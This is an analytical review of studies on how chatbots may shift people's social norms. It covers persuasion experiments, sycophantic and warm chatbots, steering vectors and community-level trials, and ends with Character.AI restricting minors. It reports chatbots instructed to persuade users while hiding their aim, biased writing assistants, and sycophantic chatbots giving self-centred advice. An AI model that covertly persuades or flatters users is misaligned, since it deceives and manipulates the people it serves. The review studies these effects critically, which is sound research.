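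In the second experiment, the researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier. Opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and genetically modified crops moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shifts could have faded within days.

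An opinion about school tests is a personal attitude, and nobody has shown that writing assistants change norms in the same way. However, the failed warnings suggest that telling teenagers a chatbot may be biased might not protect them.

### What adolescents think of a chatbot's style

Experiments with adolescents are much rarer. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. They read two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored his or her ideas for a group project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot claims to care, says it is proud of the student and promises its support. In the "transparent" version, it is kind but points out that AI has no feelings. Both chatbots encourage the student to talk to the group again.

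| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 67% | 53% |
| Transparent | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

These figures leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. When those people are included, about 60% of the adolescents preferred the relational chatbot. Adolescents also rated it as more human-like and trustworthy, and felt emotionally closer to it. Those who preferred it were more anxious, on average, than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships.

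Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, but the average ratings were 4.29 out of 5 for the relational one and 3.88 for the transparent one. Their test, which adjusted for background factors, did not show a clear difference, but a simple comparison would, given the number of participants and the reported spread of scores. The relational chatbot may therefore have been popular partly because its advice seemed more useful.

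The adolescents' preference for one chatbot over another does not show whether they adopted its views. They read somebody else's conversation, and Kim and colleagues did not ask them before or after what they believed about speaking up in a group. These questions would have been easy to add, because the transparent chatbot makes claims about what other students do and feel, including "Many students worry about seeming annoying." A shy 12-year-old who disliked its manner might still have learnt from this that her worry was common. Her preference for the other chatbot would not have revealed that change in a descriptive norm.

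The adult experiments also suggest that how much people like a chatbot can differ from how much it influences them. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much when they thought it came from AI. Teng and colleagues' participants liked the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally, although only the persuasive one had tried to change their minds. Preference probably matters more for how much people use a chatbot. If anxious adolescents like the relational style best, they may spend more time with chatbots that use it, which would give those chatbots more opportunities to influence them.

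### A chatbot with no instruction to persuade

Teng and colleagues' software gave the chatbot each participant's rating and told it to push that rating in a given direction while hiding its aim. The biased writing assistants also favoured one side throughout. A general-purpose chatbot answering a girl's question about jealousy usually isn't set up to promote a particular view. Its replies can still favour one, but which one may depend on what she asks and how she words it.

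Whether conversations push in the same direction makes a large difference to the total effect. If each conversation shifts a rating by half a point and all of them push the same way, the average shift is 0.5 points. If 55% push one way and 45% the other, the average is 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05 points, a tenth as much. Persuasion experiments therefore come closer to showing how much a chatbot could change people's views than how much it usually does.

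An ordinary chatbot might also push users in a different direction from Teng and colleagues' chatbot, which argued against participants' first judgements. Someone who gave a scenario 8 out of 9 heard reasons for leniency, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would be more likely to agree with her and move her towards 9. We can learn little from their experiment about how easily that happens, because none of its chatbots argued for a more extreme view.

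People can pick up a bias from a system that doesn't argue with them. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. After 300 rounds, their own judgements had become more biased. But few people have firm views about whether a group of strangers looks sad, so moral judgements may be harder to shift.

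Researchers have tested friendly everyday conversation even less. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, had 52 people from a university in Singapore talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a day over five days, and keep a journal for another five. Participants' general attitudes to AI were similar after both activities, but they rated it as more empathetic and lifelike after the conversations. The questionnaires covered AI and the participants' own well-being, but not what they considered normal or acceptable between people.

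## Randomised trials lasting days or weeks

In longer trials, people return to the same chatbot for days or weeks. This is much shorter than a school year, but it can show whether an effect grows, fades or appears only with repetition. Four such trials each had between about 1,000 and 2,000 participants, all adults. The researchers have not yet reported any effects on beliefs about how people should treat one another. But the trials produced evidence about attitudes to AI, and they show what a trial on adolescents' norms would need to do differently.

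### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested conversations on subjects close to the 14-year-old's. They analysed data from 992 adults, aged 34 on average, who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries, forgiving someone, or planning a difficult conversation.

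The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot started afresh each day. The memory chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and the survey chatbot received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's life, personality and values.

Participants rated how comfortable they were with four statements about what is acceptable for people to do with AI, once before the first conversation and again after the last. They probably used a seven-point scale, as they did for a similar question about asking for advice. The last two columns of the table compare final ratings, adjusted for initial ratings.

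| It is acceptable for people to... | Average rise, all participants | Memory group compared with control | Survey group compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| share intimate information with AI | +0.74 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| have friendships with AI | +0.47 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| seek emotional support and care from AI | +0.45 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| seek advice from AI | +0.17 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

The rises are fairly large for five days. The reported margins of error imply that the rise for sharing intimate information was about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, and the rises for friendship and care were each about a third.

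The differences between groups are smaller, and all count against the idea that a chatbot that knows its user makes people more accepting of AI. If the three groups were the same size and started at the same level, acceptance of seeking advice rose by about 0.29 points in the control group, 0.14 in the survey group and 0.07 in the memory group.

Three of the eight differences were statistically significant: both differences for advice and the memory group's difference for care. But these analyses were exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. If there were no real effects, eight independent tests would have about a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. Only the memory group's result for advice would remain significant after a standard correction.

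Even that result may not be due to memory. The two personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control chatbot, including on how to tailor their replies. After the first conversation, when the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, its users were already less willing to act on its advice than the control group, so the instructions may have caused the difference.

Akbulut and colleagues also set out to study norms between people, but all their norm questions concern AI. Their nearest result is about comfort with asking other people for advice. They report that participants in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts, while those in the survey group showed no such decline for friends or experts. At the end, the survey group's advantage over the control group was 0.30 points out of seven for experts and a less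 certain 0.25 for friends. These figures appear to be relative to the groups' difference in comfort with the chatbot, so the plain differences are probably nearer 0.23 and 0.18. Becoming less comfortable asking friends for advice is also quite different from changing one's view of how to treat them.

### Why a rise in every group is hard to interpret

Akbulut and colleagues attribute several of their findings to repeated exposure because those findings occurred in all three groups. But everyone in the trial used AI, so nobody knows how their answers would have changed without it. The rises in acceptance have at least three possible explanations.

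Conversations with the chatbot may really have changed people's minds. Someone who doubts that a machine can offer comfort may feel differently after a chatbot helps her prepare for a painful talk with her brother.

Repeated questioning could also have affected the results. After each conversation, participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot, how intimate the conversation had been and whether they would act on the advice. Answering such questions for five days may make confiding in AI seem ordinary, whatever the chatbot says. Spending an hour or more thinking about relationships could change people's answers too, even without a chatbot.

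The third possibility is a demand effect, in which participants guess what a study is about and adjust their answers to fit. After several days of questions about closeness and intimacy, many could have worked out that the researchers were studying whether people grow attached to AI. Those who wanted to help, or to appear consistent after sharing so much, might then have rated sharing as more acceptable.

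Dropout is a less likely explanation. About one in ten of those who had the first conversation did not finish, and they may have liked the chatbot less. But their ratings would have had to fall by an average of about four points to cancel out the 0.45-point rise for emotional support.

Comparisons between the randomised groups largely avoid these problems. All three groups answered the same questions on the same days, and the researchers did not tell participants which chatbot they had until the end. Repeated questioning and guesses about the study should therefore have affected the groups about equally. The 0.22-point difference between the memory and control groups, though much smaller than the 0.74-point rise, is thus better evidence of a causal effect. However, it compares one kind of chatbot with another, so it does not measure the effect of using a chatbot rather than none.

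To measure the effect of using a chatbot, researchers need a group without one, and preferably two such groups. Here is how the results of a trial might look, with invented figures for the acceptability of seeking emotional support from AI:

| Group | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Takes only the first and last surveys | 0.10 |
| Writes privately about the same topics each day and takes every survey | 0.25 |
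| Talks to a chatbot about the same topics each day and takes every survey | 0.45 |

Of the chatbot group's 0.45-point rise, taking the survey twice and anything else that happened that week would account for 0.10, and daily reflection and extra questions would account for another 0.15. Only the remaining 0.20 could come from the chatbot. If the only comparison group had been the one that just took the surveys, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with 0.35.

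Some of the 0.20 could still be a demand effect, because people who have talked to a chatbot all week have more reason to think the study is about AI than people who have kept a diary. Researchers can reduce this problem by placing the important questions among many others, or by asking them weeks later in a survey that doesn't mention chatbots. They can also measure it by telling a random half of the participants that the research team expects ratings to rise, and telling the other half that the team expects ratings to fall. If the two halves give much the same answers, people's guesses about the study's purpose probably have little effect on their ratings.

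Demand effects might be weaker in a trial about norms between people, since participants would be less likely to guess that a chatbot study was about looking through a partner's phone. They could be stronger if the trial asked about consent, because most teenagers know which answer adults want.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI. They recruited 1,400 American adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. Participants in the other three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a chatbot that was sycophantic (supporting the user's views), neutral (presenting several perspectives) or challenging (offering counterarguments). All three chatbots used the same underlying model and kept no memory of earlier conversations.

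The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm. Participants discussed questionable choices they were considering or had already made, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting their sleep. This made a difference between the chatbots easier to detect, but the results may therefore overstate the effect of sycophancy in ordinary use, where much of the conversation is about homework or recipes.

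People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also more inclined to seek its advice, relative to that of close friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

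These results give some support to Thao Ha's idea that constant validation leads people to expect the same from friends and partners. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. But the sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how well participants felt understood by other people, so the gap was smaller mainly because they felt better understood by the chatbot than the neutral group did.

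The results do not support the theory that chatbots displace human contact, at least over three weeks. Time with other people is a crude measure, though, because a participant could spend as many evenings with her friends as before but stop bringing them her difficult questions.

The group without AI does less to clarify these findings than one might hope. It took only the first and last surveys and had no task in between, whereas the researchers measured satisfaction during the three weeks. The main paper reports no comparison of satisfaction between the sycophantic group and the group without AI. It therefore shows that the two chatbots had different effects, but not whether the sycophantic one made people less satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot. Several possibilities fit the same two averages:

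| If people without AI would have averaged... | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot | Effect of the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 5.51 | None | +0.19 |
| 5.60 | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| 5.70 | −0.19 | None |
| 5.80 | −0.29 | −0.10 |

In the first case, a neutral chatbot would be good for people's social lives and a sycophantic one would be harmless. In the last case, both would be harmful. The right advice to parents and to companies designing chatbots would depend on which case is true.

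Even if the group without AI had rated its satisfaction, any difference between it and the chatbot groups could have come from either the conversations or the questions, because the chatbot groups answered questions after every conversation and every week. A group without AI should take the same surveys at the same times, apart from those about the chatbot itself.

The groups also must stay comparable until the end. In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of participants did not complete all 12 conversations, and 10% of the group without AI did not complete both surveys. Finishing 12 conversations takes more commitment than finishing two surveys, so the people who remain in each group may differ. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced this problem by including people with missing answers in their analysis.

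An analysis of the conversations in their trial found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. Participants were also more willing to act on it. The trial was a good opportunity to test whether three weeks of such advice changes what people think they owe a friend, but its measures of satisfaction and preferred sources of advice can't show this. The separate test of blame and perspective-taking covered only one conversation.

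### Giving warmth in measured doses

Comparing two chatbots can show that a feature matters, but not how much of it is needed to produce an effect or whether more of it always produces a larger effect. Medical researchers answer such questions by giving patients different doses. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) similarly varied a chatbot's warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

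A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. Kirk and colleagues created another list of the same length, called a steering vector, and added it to the numbers at one layer:

new internal state = original internal state + *λ* × steering vector

The vector was trained on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. In a warm reply, the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship, for instance by joking, expressing emotion, claiming experiences of its own or showing interest in the user's life.

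The number *λ* sets how much of the vector is added to the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 the full vector is added, and at −1 the full vector is subtracted, which makes the model formal and distant. The trial used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In an earlier test, 297 people rated conversations at different settings, and perceived warmth rose roughly linearly with *λ*.

Written instructions would have been simpler but less reliable. When simulated users asked a chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points. With written instructions, a participant in a trial lasting weeks who told a cold chatbot to act like a friend would be changing her own treatment.

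The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomised the dose of warmth, whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, each independently of the others. About 400 participants received each dose.

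The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Sees the chatbot as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thinks AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feels understood by the chatbot and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Feels sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
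| Believes AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

Since the researchers assigned the doses at random, the warmth steering probably caused these differences. But in tests outside the trial, the same steering also made the model more sycophantic, with scores rising from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Some of the differences may therefore be due to the chatbot's agreement rather than its friendliness. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary them independently, giving some people a friendly chatbot that disagreed with them and others a formal one that flattered them.

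Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were highest at the moderate dose of warmth, 0.5, and lower at 1, perhaps because people found the warmest chatbot excessive. A trial that compared only the normal chatbot with the warmest version could have missed the strongest effect. Similarly, a chatbot that openly praised persistence after a refusal might influence a 14-year-old less than one that only occasionally mentioned it as normal, because she would notice that something was wrong with the first.

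Four weeks of warm rather than cold conversation had no detectable effect on emotional health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a small effect is unlikely. The effect on loneliness and social connection was not significant either.

### One conversation or twenty

Some effects changed considerably over the month. People rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones at the first conversation, but only four points more by the twentieth. Participants' sadness when each week's conversations ended grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. A one-day trial would have overestimated how much people enjoy warmth and underestimated how attached they become.

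Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the five versions and answered another survey about a month later. The warm versions had no clear effect on belief in AI consciousness (+0.9 points) or on the wish for future companionship (+1.3). In the trial with four weeks of conversations, these effects were 4.9 and 5.8 points.

The researchers conclude that such beliefs change only with repetition. That may be right, but the two groups also differed in how recently they had talked to the chatbot. People in the longer trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while those in the shorter one answered a month after theirs. A single session might have changed their beliefs just as much at first, with the effect fading before anyone measured it.

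The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two trials, although they recruited both groups from the same pool. This weakens another comparison. At the end of the longer trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Kirk and colleagues say they were twice as likely to do so as people who had had a single session, but that figure is an odds ratio. It implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye, so the longer group was roughly 1.6 times as likely to. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may also already be more inclined to say goodbye to a chatbot.

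A better design would randomise the number and timing of conversations, and then question everyone on the same day. Suppose each conversation shifts a belief by one unit. After four weeks, the results would depend on whether the shifts last:

| Randomly assigned group | If each shift fades within a day | If every shift lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No conversations | 0 | 0 |
| One conversation on the first day | 0 | 1 |
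| One conversation on the last day | 1 | 1 |
| One conversation each weekday | 1 | 20 |

The two single-conversation groups show how much of the effect lasts a month, and the last two rows show whether repetition adds anything. Actual results would probably fall between the two columns. Another survey a few months later would help, because a belief that took 20 conversations to change might take longer to change back.

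### When participants choose their own dose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 adults by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and the researchers collected more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

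The assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so confounding or reverse causation could explain this link, just as they could in a survey.

The other trials also contain comparisons that were not randomised. Kirk and colleagues found that people who felt sadder when their conversations ended were more interested in future AI companionship, but the trial did not randomise sadness. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that the narrower gap in feeling understood explains 41% of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on satisfaction. They did not randomise the gap, so that figure has the same weakness.

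To test the effect of heavy use, researchers could randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for 30. Many would not follow the instructions exactly, but it would still be fair to compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Limiting the comparison to those who complied would again mean comparing people who had partly chosen how much they used the chatbot.

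None of the four trials recorded an effect of a randomly assigned *amount* of conversation on a social norm, the effect that matters most for a teenager who talks to a chatbot all year.

### Norms about AI and norms about people

The trials provide better evidence about how people view AI than about how they view one another.

| Trial | Measures closest to a norm | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
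| Akbulut and colleagues | Whether it is acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from AI, or to confide in it | Using AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with social interactions, and whether to ask AI or people for advice | The participant's own social life |
| Kirk and colleagues | Whether the chatbot is a tool or a friend, and whether AI is conscious | The nature of AI |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, socialising and dependence on the chatbot | The participant's own well-being |

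Someone can become much more accepting of AI friendship without changing her mind about friendship between people. The 14-year-old might decide that telling a chatbot her secrets isn't odd, and still think the same as before about looking through her boyfriend's phone. Attitudes to AI may also be easier to change. Chatbots are new, and many people have no settled view of how to treat them, whereas even a 14-year-old has spent years learning what her friends will put up with.

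The two kinds of norm can overlap. If the girl pastes her boyfriend's private messages into a chatbot to ask what he meant, she is both using AI and sharing something he told her in confidence. Akbulut and colleagues asked whether it is acceptable for people to share intimate information about *themselves*. A question about sharing a partner's information would have tested whether greater comfort with AI affects what people think they owe each other.

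Kirk and colleagues may have more relevant data. Once a week, their participants discussed a moral dilemma with the chatbot in a task designed to measure persuasion. The results, which the researchers plan to publish separately, should help show whether a warmer chatbot has more influence on moral judgements. But like the shorter experiments, the task measures personal judgements rather than perceived norms.

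A trial could measure such beliefs with a few extra questions. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial had one conversation about boundaries and another about conflict and forgiveness. Before the first day and after the last, the researchers could have asked them to estimate how many people their age would read a partner's messages, and how many would think it wrong. Because participants were randomly assigned to one of three chatbots, the researchers could then have compared how these estimates changed in each group.

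### What a trial with teenagers would need

Adults can agree for themselves to spend a month with an unusually warm or sycophantic chatbot. Whether minors can take part depends largely on how risky the study is. American federal rules treat a study as minimal risk if its likely harms are no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations. Letting teenagers continue with a general-purpose chatbot they already use might qualify, but assigning them a companion chatbot that researchers expect to weaken their views on consent almost certainly would not. Unless riskier research could directly benefit the children taking part, the rules allow it on healthy children only in narrow circumstances.

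Debriefing, in which researchers explain a study's true purpose at the end, would not make such a trial acceptable. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, telling adults about the bias afterwards did not reverse its influence. If researchers deliberately taught a 14-year-old that most couples keep asking after a refusal, they could not be sure that debriefing would undo that belief.

Researchers could instead test an improvement on what teenagers already have. One group would continue with an ordinary chatbot, and the other would get a version that challenges users more often, avoids unsupported claims about what "most couples" do and suggests talking to a friend. Comparing the groups would show whether the ordinary chatbot does worse than the more careful one, without exposing anyone to something worse than usual. However, the contrast between the groups would be smaller, so the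 trial would need more participants. It also couldn't show how much damage the worst companion chatbots do.

A chatbot that seems cautious can also have drawbacks. After saying goodbye to the coldest version in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of people felt more negative about it, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version. A trial with teenagers should therefore begin with a small pilot. In a pilot with 119 adults, Akbulut and colleagues found that the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

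A group without AI raises a different problem, because some teenagers tell only a chatbot when they are distressed. Asking them to stop for several weeks could remove their only source of support, however imperfect, so the researchers would have to offer another, such as quick access to a counsellor. They could also ask participants to avoid only conversations about relationships and let them keep using chatbots for homework. Many teenagers would break these rules anyway, and they need to be able to admit this without getting into trouble.

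The consent forms that parents and teenagers sign should specify who can read the conversations. If parents can, teenagers will avoid the subjects the trial is about. If nobody can, a disclosure of abuse or a plan for suicide might go unnoticed. A reasonable arrangement would keep conversations private from parents except when someone is in danger, and software would flag conversations for trained staff to check the same day. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, but participants used it only to report technical problems. An embarrassed 14-year-old might not press such a button even when something was badly wrong.

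Researchers should also decide beforehand what would make them stop the trial. An independent committee could review the results every few weeks and end the trial if one group's beliefs about consent were clearly getting worse. A bonus for finishing, like the extra $10 Ibrahim and colleagues paid adults for completing all 12 conversations, may keep a teenager in a trial she would like to leave. Paying teenagers for each session would leave them freer to stop.

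Researchers should plan the end of the trial as carefully as the beginning. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, adults who had talked to a chatbot for no more than ten minutes a day became sadder about losing it as the last day approached. Researchers should tell teenagers the end date at the start, reduce the conversations gradually and check on them some weeks later. At that check, they could also ask again about phones, refusals and what the teenagers believe everyone else in their school year thinks.

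## Natural experiments and trials in whole communities

The trials with adults assigned chatbots to individuals. But norms are shared, so they may change only when many people in the same school or village encounter the same idea and know that the others have too. Researchers have to compare whole communities to detect that kind of change. Nobody appears to have done this for chatbots and adolescents' norms, but researchers have made well-known attempts with a radio drama, a school programme and a reality television series.

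### A radio drama in Rwanda

Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested a radio soap opera made for Rwanda ten years after the 1994 genocide, which radio broadcasts had helped to incite. *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") is about two communities that stand for Hutus and Tutsis. A boy and a girl, one from each community, fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, and other characters speak out against leaders who call for violence.

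Paluck sorted 12 communities into six similar pairs. In each pair, one community chosen at random heard the drama and the other heard a soap opera about health. Forty adults took part in each community. Every month for a year, research assistants played them four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo. The drama was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it and promised them a stereo and the full set of cassettes at the end.

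After the year, all 480 participants said how far they agreed with a series of statements, which Paluck had divided into personal beliefs and social norms. Here are some of them:

| Statement, in short | Paluck's category | Drama listeners compared with health listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence comes about suddenly | Belief | No difference |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | No clear difference |
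| People can recover from trauma | Belief | Agreed less |
| I tell my children to marry within our group | Norm | Agreed less |
| When we disagree with someone, we should keep quiet | Norm | Agreed less |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | No clear difference |

The effect on advice about marriage was fairly large. Someone with a 50% chance of telling her children to marry within the group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of listening to the drama. Yet drama listeners were no more likely to believe that mixed marriages bring peace.

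Paluck also observed what people did. At a farewell party, each community received its stereo and cassettes and had to decide how to share them. The health groups usually handed everything to the local authority without argument, whereas in most of the drama groups somebody objected. The drama groups made a combined total of 14 dissenting proposals and remarks about cooperation, and the health groups made two. The drama group made more in all six pairs, which would happen by luck no more than about once in 64 trials if the drama had no effect.

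Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived norms and behaviour but did little to change personal beliefs, and that campaigns against prejudice may do better to target norms. Psychologists often cite the trial for this contrast, but the contrast depends on how Paluck sorted the statements. Only the statement about mistrust is clearly about what other people in the community do, and the drama had no clear effect on responses to it. Views on whether people should keep quiet are closer to personal attitudes, and advising one's children is a kind of behaviour. The belief statements were mostly about matters of fact, such as how violence begins, of which participants had terrible first-hand experience. The trial is therefore better evidence that a year of fiction can change people's views on how to behave than that it can change their beliefs about their neighbours. Similarly, the 14-year-old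 might come to think it all right to look through her boyfriend's phone while still believing that this damages trust.

Listening together may have been essential. People laughed, called out encouragement to the characters and talked about the story afterwards, so everybody could see how the others reacted. Paluck points out that someone listening alone learns an idea, while someone in a group also learns that the others have heard it. The trial had no comparison group of people who listened alone, so nobody can say how much this mattered. If it did matter, a chatbot's replies may do little to change teenagers' shared expectations until teenagers start discussing those replies with each other.

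### Spreading a norm through a school

*Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020) describes a much larger trial, which studied talk between friends in 56 public middle schools in New Jersey in the 2012–13 school year. The researchers first gave 24,191 students a list of everyone at their school and asked them to name up to ten people they had recently chosen to spend time with. They used the answers to map each school's social life and identify its "social referents", the 10% of students whom the most schoolmates had named.

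They then chose 28 of the schools at random. In each one they listed students of both sexes from every year group and invited a random half to join an anti-conflict programme. The 728 invited students, about 26 per school, met programme staff every two weeks to discuss conflicts at their school and plan how to deal with them. The students used Instagram, posters and wristbands to spread the message, according to Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016).

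The 30% in that headline refers to disciplinary reports of conflict between students. *An anti bullying program that works big time* (Blattman, 2016) quotes the same figure. *Correction* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2018) lowered the figure to 25% and noted that the overall effect on these reports was not statistically significant. The records also covered only 49 of the 56 schools. The programme may well have reduced conflict, but the trial does not establish this.

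There is better evidence that students influenced one another. According to the summary Blattman quotes, the programme had a stronger effect in schools where more of the invited students were social referents, and these students spread the perception that conflict was less normal. The researchers chose the invited students by lot, so the number of social referents in each group was largely due to chance.

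Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, measured how far the influence reached by comparing how many students reported wearing one of the programme's wristbands. They included the 2,050 students who had been on the lists and so could have received an invitation. Almost none of those in schools without the programme reported wearing a wristband.

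| Student's position in a school with the programme | Increase in the chance of wearing a wristband |
|---|---|
| Took part | About 30 percentage points |
| Did not take part, but had a friend who did | About 15 points |
| Neither took part nor had a friend who did | About 6 points (plausible range −7 to 18) |

This is interference, in which one person's exposure changes another person's beliefs or behaviour. Because of it, comparing students only within the same school would understate the programme's effect. Participants were about 15 percentage points more likely to wear a wristband than classmates who had a participating friend, but that gap is only half of the programme's effect on participants, because the participants' friends had changed too.

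Wearing a wristband is weak evidence of what a student believes, though. The wristbands came from the programme, so students at other schools had little chance of getting one, and some students may have worn one only because a friend gave it to them.

The trial suggests that chatbots' influence on a school's norms depends partly on which students use them most. Popular students who pick up an idea about jealousy or refusals from a chatbot may spread it to classmates who have never used one, while heavy users with few friends may not pass it on. Researchers could find out how well connected the heaviest users are by adding the question about whom students spend time with to a survey of chatbot use.

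### A television series and teenage births

When something reaches a whole country at once, such as a national television series in the United States, researchers cannot choose at random which towns receive it. They look instead for places that it affected more than others.

The MTV reality series *16 and Pregnant* began in June 2009, when American teenage birth rates were already falling. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, compared areas where many young people watched MTV with areas where few did. The method is called difference-in-differences:

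estimated effect = (change in the more exposed group) − (change in the less exposed group)

Suppose births per 1,000 teenage girls fell from 50 to 42 in areas with many MTV viewers, and from 40 to 35 in areas with few. The estimated effect of the series is the difference between the two falls, 8 − 5, or three fewer births per 1,000 girls. The areas' different starting levels don't matter. But the estimate relies on the assumption of *parallel trends*, meaning that without the series, births would have fallen by five in both kinds of area. If they would have fallen by eight anyway where MTV was popular, the series had no effect.

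Kearney and Levine's version covered 205 television markets from 2005 to 2010. They used MTV's ratings from the year before the series started to predict how many young people in each area would watch it. Using actual viewing figures could have biased the results, because people might have watched more in areas where teenage pregnancy was becoming a concern. Kearney and Levine (2014) estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3%, which was 24% of the total decline in the period. They also reported that the series increased interest in contraception on Google and Twitter.

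Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, argue that birth trends were not parallel across areas. Between 2005 and 2010, births fell by 1.9% a year among white teenagers, 2.9% among Black teenagers and 6.3% among Hispanic teenagers. Black women and girls made up 7.6% of the female population in the quarter of areas with the lowest MTV ratings and 20.3% in the quarter with the highest. Births could therefore have fallen faster in the areas that watched more MTV for reasons unconnected with television, especially during the recession that began shortly before the series. The estimated effect shrank to about a third when Jaeger and colleagues allowed trends to vary with an area's ethnic make-up, and to about a tenth when they also allowed them to vary with its unemployment rate. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

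They also ran placebo tests, in which they pretended that the series had started on each of 11 earlier dates. These tests should have shown no effect, but in their simplest analysis, nine of the 11 showed a significant one.

Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, had already replied to an earlier version of the critique. They pointed out that the critique reproduced every result in the original study. They conceded that trends differed in some earlier years, but said this did not matter if the trends were parallel from 2005 on. They added that births dropped abruptly when the series began. They also objected that the placebo tests reused much of the same data, so several failures might amount to only one. This last objection has some force, since Jaeger and colleagues themselves report that none of the 11 results survives the strictest correction for multiple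 tests.

Kearney and Levine also ran their own placebo test, with a pretend start in early 2008. The estimate was −1.3, which was not significant, compared with −3.6 for the real start. But the placebo effect could plausibly have been anywhere from −4.6 to +2.0. That range includes effects as large as the real one, so the test offers little reassurance.

The critique is more convincing on balance, mainly because the result depends heavily on ethnic make-up and the 2016 reply does not address this dependence. In Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner's *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, the link with Google searches and tweets also disappears or reverses once the analysis includes periods without new episodes. Jaeger and colleagues accept that the series may still have prevented some births, but nobody measured whether viewers had changed their minds about what was normal or acceptable, or had only learnt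 how exhausting it is to care for a baby.

### When Character.AI closed its chats to minors

A similar opportunity arose for chatbots in late 2025. On 29 October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit further. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters, while adults kept full access. Researchers could therefore in principle compare users just under 18 with users just over 18.

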